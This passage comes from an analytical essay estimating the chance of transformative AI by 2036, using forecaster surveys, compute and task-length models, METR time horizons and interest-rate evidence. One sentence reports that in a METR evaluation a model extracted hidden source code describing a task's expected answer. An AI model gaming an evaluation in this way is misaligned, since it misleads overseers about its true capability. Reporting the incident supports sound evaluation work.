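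If that 15.6% is spread evenly over the 18 years, the yearly hazard is about 0.9%, which gives about 9% for the ten years to the end of 2036. The ten-year figure is lower if the hazard rises as AI improves. The same calculation for the first question gives over 25% by the end of 2036 and about 34% by 2043.

The form of the question probably explains part of the gap. A forecaster who draws a smooth curve over nearly two centuries can easily put more probability on the next decade than she would if asked about that decade directly. AI Impacts found a similar difference between its two answer formats. Caplan's question is therefore the better guide to a small probability of something happening by a deadline, though a forecast that 37 people made before 2025 is weak evidence. Traders on Manifold were much less sceptical. In mid-2025, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* stood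 at 25% for a year of such growth before 2035, and a companion market stood at 45% for one before 2043, but only 44 people had traded in the first and 30 in the second.

Metaculus also has newer forecasts of ordinary economic statistics in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. On 18 October 2026, the median forecast was that American employment would be 3.3% lower in 2035 than in 2025, with a one-in-four chance of a fall of more than 12.8%. If the lower half of that distribution is extended with the bell-shaped curve used in the site's tool, the chance that employment falls by a quarter or more is about 7%, and the chance that it falls by a third or more is about 3%. A curve with a fatter tail would raise both probabilities. For labour productivity, the median forecast was a 29% rise over the decade, or about 2.6% a year. A single year of explosive growth could exceed the rise forecast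 for the whole decade.

One Metaculus forecaster explained why jobs might disappear slowly by pointing to photo processing workers. Digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete, yet employment in the occupation took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half. The forecaster also expected that new companies built around AI would need several years to displace older ones, and that many jobs would include a long list of tasks that AI can't yet do well.

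Other Metaculus users expect far more disruption. The median forecast from 28 of them is that 39.7% of Americans will be in work five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI is November 2030. If both forecasts refer to the same kind of AI, and the share in work would stay low afterwards, the two medians together imply about a 25% chance that employment falls by around a third by late 2035, about eight times the figure from the labour forecasts.

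The labour forecasts deserve more trust because more people made them, the questions will be resolved using official statistics, and five of the forecasters are professionals whom Metaculus selected for their records and required to explain their reasoning. So a probability below ten percent that American employment will fall by a quarter by 2035 is credible, although it depends on extrapolating the tail of the forecast. But AI could transform science without putting a quarter of workers out of a job, and the Industrial Revolution didn't leave most people unemployed.

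## Models built on training compute and task length since 2022

Since 2022, some forecasters have built models that calculate a date from the growth of training compute or from the length of the tasks AI can do, whereas Metaculus users and teams like Samotsvety forecast mostly by judgment. With the inputs their builders prefer, these models put the chance of AI that can do most research work by 2036 well above ten percent. But the models rely largely on tasks that a computer can check, and progress on those may not carry over to other work.

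### The Direct Approach

Cotra based her compute requirement on the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, first released in 2023, instead estimates how much computation would make a language model's scientific writing indistinguishable from a scientist's. Epoch thought that AI able to do this would probably be transformative. The estimate starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the errors of language models of different sizes:

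L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became. If E reflects only the unpredictability of human writing, then L − E measures how much the model's text differs from a person's per token. Halving that difference doubles the text a perfect judge needs to tell the two apart.

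Epoch's staff guessed, based on the length of a scientific manuscript, that a transformative model would have to fool a human judge for 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. They also guessed that a human needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge to detect the model. The geometric mean of the range, about 21,000 tokens for a human, is therefore equivalent to about 400 for a perfect judge. If a perfect judge is to need that many tokens to reach odds of ten to one, L − E must fall to about 0.006. By a rough calculation with Epoch's central values, this takes about 10³⁴ operations.

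Epoch treats such figures as soft upper bounds, because researchers may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore scaled them down, turning 10³⁴ into about 3 × 10³¹. The model then projects spending, chips and algorithms, and counts how many simulated futures reach the requirement by each year. It gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. A straight line between those gives about 65% by 2036, or a little under 60% excluding the years to 2026.

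These numbers are sensitive to changes in the model. Epoch released it with a median of 2036, and later changes moved the median to 2029. The exponents α and β matter even more. Raising both by 0.05, the standard deviation Epoch gave each, cuts the requirement in the example above from 10³⁴ operations to about 10²⁹, and lowering both by the same amount raises it to about 10⁴⁰.

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about an early version of the method, objected that E may have nothing to do with human-level writing, because it is only the lowest error that one kind of model can reach on one kind of data. If so, a model could get close to E and still write text that a judge easily recognises as machine-written. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, which is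 very different from a forecast of when AI will transform the world.

Epoch said that the model's output was not its authors' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a more cautious 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. At a constant hazard from 2023, that implies about 27% for any ten-year period.

### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

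The Direct Approach takes the growth of spending and the pace of algorithmic progress from past data. Davidson tries to explain both in his 2023 takeoff model. He divides the economy and AI research into tasks, and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Automation raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute and allows more automation. The user has to supply the effective compute needed to automate every cognitive task, and how much less is needed to automate the first fifth.

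The model's central date for AGI was 2043 before Crox updated its inputs and 2030 afterwards. A central date doesn't give the probability of AGI by 2036, but if 2043 was the median, that probability was below ten percent only if the model put more than a 40 percent chance on AGI arriving between 2036 and 2043. The compute requirement is too uncertain to justify such a narrow forecast.

Epoch's GATE model of 2025 adds investors and consumers, who decide how much of the economy's output to put into chips and AI research. It then calculates how quickly tasks are automated and how much the economy grows. Epoch offered it as a way to explore scenarios and gave no headline probability for 2036, so it doesn't support a figure above or below ten percent.

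### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI systems' abilities directly and does not need to know how much compute they require. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals did most of the more than one hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length. In simplified form, the curve is

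P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026 and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the first figure was exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.84, and the model would succeed on about 36% of tasks twice that long.

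A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do every job a person finishes in two days. METR's testers came to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knew the project could have been much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

METR warned in May that its task-length measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set had too few tasks that hard. The problem had already appeared in February with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for that model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the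 expected answer.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

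Other estimates of the doubling time are four months and seven months. The seven-month figure comes from METR's earlier work, which included years when progress was slower. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

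### From two days of work to a year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working year takes seven doublings, which is 28 months at four months per doubling and about four years at seven. The table repeats the calculation for 80% success and for the newer reading, taken as 40 hours at 50% success.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each | Average doubling time that would miss 2036 |
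|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026, 50% success | 7.0 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 | over 18 months |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026, 80% success | 9.3 | mid-2029 | late 2031 | over 13 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 5.6 | autumn 2028 | early 2030 | over 21 months |

Even at an 80% success rate, progress would miss the deadline only if it were about half as fast as the slower estimate, or less. But the extrapolation gives a date for only one kind of task, and a model with a horizon of 2,000 hours would not necessarily be transformative AI.

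### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, uses a model that also calculates how much AI speeds up AI research and feeds the result back into the growth of effective compute. In the model, AI first takes over coding and then gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the team calls research taste.

The model has several milestones. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. A superhuman AI researcher passes a similar test for the whole research staff. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task and is the milestone closest to AGI.

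*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the December 2025 version forecast an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. At that time the team relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. In August 2026 the team gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The simplest version of that method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI doubled programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, moves the date to 2030.

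Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the full model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder from about 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Governments or companies might deliberately slow it down, but the chance that they delay an automated coder beyond 2036 would have to be almost 90% to bring Halstead's 80% below 10%.

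### The revision of November 2026

The team's forecasts moved much earlier after METR investigated Anthropic's research from August to October. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that if the acceleration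 compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also said that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

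METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster. But economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the revision went in the right direction but some people were overreacting. He put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many forecasters were only then catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That criticism is fair, since the forecast dates were pushed back about four years in December, and Lifland's was then brought forward about three years in November. A method this volatile can't support a precise date, though none of the revisions came close to putting most of the probability after 2036.

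### The shape of the curve

AI 2027, the team's 2025 scenario, assumed that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, because a system able to do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills needed for year-long ones. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the AI 2027 curve, which showed four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about that curve, since Mythos Preview had still not reached four hours the following May.

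Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took a middle position. Its author expected the acceleration to matter eventually but gave only a 10–15% chance that it would halve the average doubling time before models could do month-long tasks with 80% success. Kokotajlo put that chance at about 35%. They disagreed partly about when skills become fully general. The Redwood author thought this happens for people at tasks of a few months, and probably later for AI.

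METR defends its choice of an exponential on the grounds that, in its 2025 paper, the curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The exponential is well supported as a description of the past, but the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential too, so the data can't rule out a later slowdown.

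If doublings slow gradually, with the next taking seven months and each later one taking 20% longer than the last, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon still grows from 16 hours to a working year by late 2033. At 80% success, the same slowdown delays that milestone until about 2039. A sceptic who requires higher reliability can therefore assume a much milder slowdown and still put the milestone after the mid-2030s.

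Limits on computing power could cause a slowdown. Training budgets can't outgrow the economy for long, and Epoch's Direct Approach caps spending on a single training run at between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. The Redwood author expected compute growth to start slowing around 2029. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2029, three doublings would remain, and they would have to average more than two years each to miss 2036.

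### Real work inside AI companies

A more serious challenge is that these models may start from task lengths that are too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark results with new data on how researchers use AI at Google and OpenAI. At 80% success, AI could do real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

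The people Naam criticises had anticipated part of this gap. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, that AI does worse on messier ones, and that AI's success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result. An expert who already knows a project may also work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would explain much of the difference. Researchers probably give better models harder assignments, so the success rate on those assignments may understate progress.

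Still, the lower starting point makes a large difference. Getting from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes almost 13 doublings. AI would reach 2,000 hours in early 2031 if each doubling took four months, and in spring 2034 if each took seven. An average doubling time of only about nine and a half months would delay this past 2036. Doublings that took seven months until the end of 2029 and a year each afterwards would also delay it past 2036.

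Naam reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts implied. If that pace continued, year-long research tasks could remain out of reach until well after 2036. But a few months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, is a weak basis for projecting ten years ahead. The data justifies giving this slow case a substantial probability, but a forecast below 10% would require giving it more than 90%.

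### From coding to research and the wider economy

A company that automated all its programming would still need people to decide which experiments to run. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

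METR compared AI models with people more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. These gains are real research progress, but people could have achieved either one for less than $10,000.

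The Redwood author expected AI to take about two years to go from 80% success on month-long benchmark tasks to doing all research engineering, and roughly another three to eighteen months to automate the rest of AI research. Even with these delays, he gave full automation of AI research a 15% chance by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. His forecast for task lengths now looks too slow. He expected AI to handle two-week tasks around the start of 2028, which implies one-week tasks in mid-2027 on his trend, but METR reported one-week tasks several months before that.

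The step to the wider economy is even less certain. TED-AI would cover office work, but someone would still have to build robots, factories and power stations. These models are based on very little data about how quickly that would happen.

### No published forecast below ten percent

| Forecast | Milestone | Published probability | Implied by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | transformative AI | 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 | about 65% |
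| Epoch AI, compute framework | transformative AI | 47% before 2043 | about 36% |
| Redwood Research | full automation of AI research | 45% by the start of 2033 | more than 45% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | automated coder | 80% by January 2035 | more than 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | more than 35–65% |

Putting forecasts from the 2022 tournament's superforecasters into the Direct Approach gives the lowest result of any change to a model's inputs, a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. If the probability rises evenly from 2023, it reaches about 15% by 2036, and it could be below 10% if it rises slowly at first. But this result relies on the same forecasts of slow spending growth that had already proved wrong by 2023, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* acknowledges that the forecasters would probably have rejected this model too.

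No published version of these models with defensible inputs gives less than a 10% chance of AI that can automate research, or do most cognitive work, by 2036. A sceptic could still build a version that does by combining the models' weak points. For example, they might assume a 50% chance that AI reaches year-long benchmark tasks in time, a 40% chance that this ability carries over to research that needs judgment, and a 40% chance that the economy then changes fast enough. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of economic transformation by 2036, but the chance of AI that can do the research is still 20%.

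A low probability is still easiest to defend when the milestone is explosive growth, but that defence relies on the history of technology and growth because models of compute and task length provide almost no evidence about that milestone.

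## Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Bond prices may provide some evidence about explosive growth, because anyone who buys a 30-year bond has to judge how much the money will matter by then. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term interest rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that market prices already reflect all public information. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away or investors are making an enormous mistake.

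### Why expected riches or extinction should raise rates

People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to die before they can spend their savings have little reason to save either. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more interest. Economists summarise this with the Ramsey rule:

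r = ρ + m + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the interest rate minus inflation, and ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption next year. The yearly risk of death is m, which Chow and colleagues include in ρ. The expected yearly growth of consumption is g, and σ measures how strongly people want to even out their consumption over time. If σ is 1, impatience is 1% and the risk of death is negligible, increasing growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

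At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated what it would have been if investors had believed Cotra's forecast of that year. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%.

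They supported the link between growth and interest rates with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. But those periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than they seem to.

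*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version, added surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth over the next ten years to be one percentage point higher, real rates were about half a percentage point higher on average. But changes in expected growth explained no more than about 10% of the changes in real rates.

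The evidence on how the risk of death affects saving comes mostly from individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. The Cold War is a closer comparison with extinction, but the forum post version of the argument reports that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, while the academic version reports that most studies found they saved more.

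### How much a ten percent chance would add to yields

Consider a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. Suppose the payment is worth almost nothing to its holder if explosive growth or extinction comes first, and AI has no other effect on the bond's value. If the probability of either event before the bond matures is p, the price falls to 1 − p times what it would otherwise be. The bond's yield, which is the yearly return to someone who buys it at that price, rises by about

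−ln(1 − p)/30

For p = 10%, the formula gives 0.35 percentage points. In the full model, a 10% chance by 2043 adds 0.5 points, but the probability keeps rising after 2043 and reaches about 15% within 30 years. For 15%, the formula gives 0.55 points, close to the full model's result.

The effect of a 2036 forecast on a 30-year bond's yield also depends on the probability of transformative AI after 2036. A 10% chance by 2036 adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield if there is no chance between 2037 and the bond's maturity. If the same yearly probability continues until maturity, the total reaches 27% over 30 years and the yield rises by 1.05 points.

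| Chance by 2036 | Added to the 30-year yield if the risk ends in 2036 | Added if the same yearly risk continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.10 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points | 1.05 points |
| 35% | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |

A fixed bond payment becomes nearly worthless only if explosive growth lasts long enough and reaches the people who buy bonds. Twenty years of 30% growth would make the economy 190 times larger, so the payment would matter very little to someone who had shared in the growth, though it could still matter a great deal to someone who had lost a job and owned no shares. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't increase how much people save out of caution or change the risk that the government defaults.

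Ordinary movements in yields are larger than the effect of a 10% chance of transformative AI. During 2022, the American 30-year real rate rose by two points, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. Their model also overestimated the rate, giving 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, 1.2 points above the actual figure. They explained that the model leaves out factors such as precautionary saving, and that the three-point difference made by Cotra's forecast is more informative than the level. That is reasonable for a difference of three points, but it doesn't help to detect a difference of one point or less.

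Anyone interpreting real yields in late 2026 also has to assume what yields would be without AI. If the 30-year real yield were 2.5%, for instance, assuming a level of 1.6% without AI would imply a 24% chance of transformative AI over 30 years, while assuming the model's 2.8% would imply no chance.

### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Researchers can avoid estimating what yields would be without AI by studying how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for releases of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10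 to 15 trading days before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models.

To check whether this was chance, the study compared the releases with dates drawn at random from the same years. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, the p-value for 15 trading days on either side of a release was 0.039, meaning that changes at least this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. For 30 trading days on either side, the p-value was 0.13, too high to rule out chance.

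The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases when the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.04. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 releases when the date moved later.

So yields fell on apparently good news about AI progress, although by Chow and colleagues' argument they should have risen. An earlier version of the study covered only 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) published that version's abstract and answered the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may well take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI releases seem to move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI, but they do not claim to know what investors have come to believe.

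In their simplest model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the declines in probability would total 2.9 points, so the yearly probability would have had to start at 2.9% or more, which is at least a 26% chance per decade. This would have added almost three points to yields in late 2022, when the 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. Reduced fear of disaster is therefore hard to accept as the main explanation, unless other news offset much of the effect between releases.

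Andrews and Farboodi found other evidence against it. If an extreme outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, a change in its probability should change their prices by the same proportion. Instead, ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation in the long run.

Other economists can explain why yields might fall even if growth doesn't. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may become poorer. Chow and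 colleagues had argued that inequality should have a smaller effect, because the rich have the most influence on asset prices and would want to save less.

Ricardo Caballero also links lower rates to wealthy investors, but he argues that they save a large share of their gains, which raises demand for safe assets. Howard Kung and colleagues think faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of declines.

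The decline in yields may not be a response to AI progress in general. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones. The average effect across all 47 models in his sample was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. His sample ends earlier and includes different models, but the result makes it risky to treat the decline as investors' judgment about transformative AI.

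### Whether informed investors could correct the price

Chow and colleagues assume that investors will correct badly wrong prices. Someone who thinks yields are too low can bet against long-term bonds, which lose value when yields rise. They estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%. They also estimated that $1 trillion or more was at stake in the American government bond market, and thought it unlikely that experienced investors would overlook that much money.

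Critics object that investors who expect transformative AI soon cannot profit from betting on it. On the definition Chow and colleagues use, transformative AI would leave investors either dead or so rich that the winnings would hardly matter. The bet is useful only if many other people come to expect transformative AI while money still matters. Investors could also act on their beliefs by spending more, but even the richest could not spend enough to affect interest rates, because that would require tens of millions of people to save less.

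Chow and colleagues acknowledged that the market might never correct itself if AI wiped out humanity overnight. They thought avoiding the bet for this reason made sense only for someone who expected a very sudden takeover and had little faith in markets. They also pointed out that a believer can gain by borrowing even if the market never corrects. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, so a small group of believers still might not move yields.

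Traders may also have no opinion on the subject. One commenter on the 2023 post thought that trading firms' internal messages would contain nothing about AI timelines and interest rates. Another noted that the trading firm Jane Street, where plenty of people read about AI risk, doesn't make bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off. Other readers doubted that investors had ignored such a widely discussed technology, given how much they could earn by thinking about it.

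Both sides cited past market reactions to unusual news. Chow and colleagues mentioned that the shares of lithium producers rose by 461% after the first public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not disclosed that the bombs used lithium. Sceptics mentioned the Covid crash, which began in American stocks on 20 February 2020, about two weeks after some of the forum's readers had started preparing to stay at home. Others replied that investors had sensibly waited for evidence that the virus was spreading in several countries. These cases are weak evidence about 30-year bonds, because investors in 1954 and 2020 could expect to find out within months whether they were right.

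### What stock prices can add

Some investors who expect transformative AI soon bet on AI stocks instead, because they expect better returns and think that ownership will still matter afterwards. High prices for these stocks show that investors expect large profits. But Chow and colleagues argue that we can't infer from these prices when investors expect transformative AI, partly because shares would be worthless if AI caused extinction. Even if AI goes well, governments might take over the company that develops it, or the company might not be listed on a stock exchange.

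Higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today. In the Ramsey rule, if σ is above 1, faster expected growth raises the interest rate by more than it raises the growth of profits, so the average stock price falls. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, so the same change in expectations about AI could raise or lower the whole stock market.

Relative prices might be more useful. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that transformative AI should raise the value of companies that supply it and lower the value of those it can replace. A growing gap in value between the two groups would be evidence that investors expect AI to take over a lot of work. But AI could make its suppliers very profitable without raising economic growth to 30%.

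The evidence from stocks so far is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found that AI releases had no lasting effect on the S&P 500 index of large American companies or on the chip maker Nvidia. They also cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' spending on AI, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth with great uncertainty. Some financial evidence therefore points to faster growth than low bond yields suggest.

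### One percent or ten percent by 2036

If the Ramsey rule holds for AI, bond yields can be evidence against high probabilities of transformative AI. At a constant yearly risk, a 50% chance by 2036 would add almost seven points to the 30-year yield, which would be hard for other influences to hide. But a 10% chance would add only about 0.3 to 1 point more than a 1% chance. Even if economists could estimate the yield without AI to within a standard error of one point, a yield exactly equal to their estimate would be only 1.1 to 1.7 times as likely with a 1% chance as with a 10% chance. That standard error is optimistic, since the model of Chow and colleagues missed by 1.2 points. The evidence is weaker still if Maresca is right that AI can lower safe interest rates.

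Markets therefore do not imply a probability below ten percent by 2036, because bond yields cannot reliably distinguish a one percent chance from a ten percent chance. Yields are even less informative about AI that can do most human work without causing explosive growth or extinction. If economists are right that very capable AI would raise growth from about 2.5% to 3.5%, even investors who were certain it was coming would push real yields up by only about one percentage point.

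## Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Some forecasters expect to wait longer for transformative AI than most of their peers do. The best known is Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Even so, he gives it about a one in three chance of happening by 2036, well above ten percent.

### What a 2045 median implies for 2036

Forecasters with the same median can give very different probabilities for earlier dates. Suppose two people in late 2026 both give AI a 50% chance of automating remote work by the end of 2045. One assumes a constant yearly hazard, which implies a 31% chance by the end of 2036. The other uses a bell curve centered on 2045 with a standard deviation of six years, which implies 7%. The bell curve requires much more confidence about the date, since it puts 80% of the probability between 2038 and 2053.

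In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil also gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years (by April 2035). A constant hazard with a 20-year median gives 29% over the same period, so his curve is much closer to a constant hazard than to the bell curve. A straight line from 30% in April 2035 to his 50% in 2045 gives about 33% by the end of 2036.

Erdil's move to 2045 was a large revision. In a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. He is still among the most cautious forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts up to April 2026 and lists Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu last. But 2045 is still 15 years earlier than the median Karnofsky gave in 2021 for transformative AI,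 though the milestones differ.

Erdil expects faster economic growth later still. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for American growth above 5% a year is between 2055 and 2060. If the hazard is constant, that median implies about a 22% chance by the end of 2036. If growth speeds up only after AI has automated most remote work, the early years should be assigned less probability, and the figure could well be below ten percent. He does expect the economy to double every year once AI has automated work, according to the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*.

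### Erdil's extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil extrapolated the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do from home, and assumed AI would have automated that work once Nvidia's revenue reached the same amount. Steady exponential growth would get Nvidia there in seven or eight years. But from early 2023 to early 2025, its revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. He chose a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He noted that internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

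Erdil acknowledged that the exact 30% affects the date, but wrote that any slowdown at all would make the wait last decades, which isn't quite right. Starting from $100 billion a year in spring 2025 and an initial doubling time of one year, revenue reaches $20 trillion around 2036 if the growth rate falls by 10% per doubling, around 2043 if it falls by 20%, and in the late 2050s if it falls by 30%. The internet boom is only one case, so we can't use it to determine which of these to expect.

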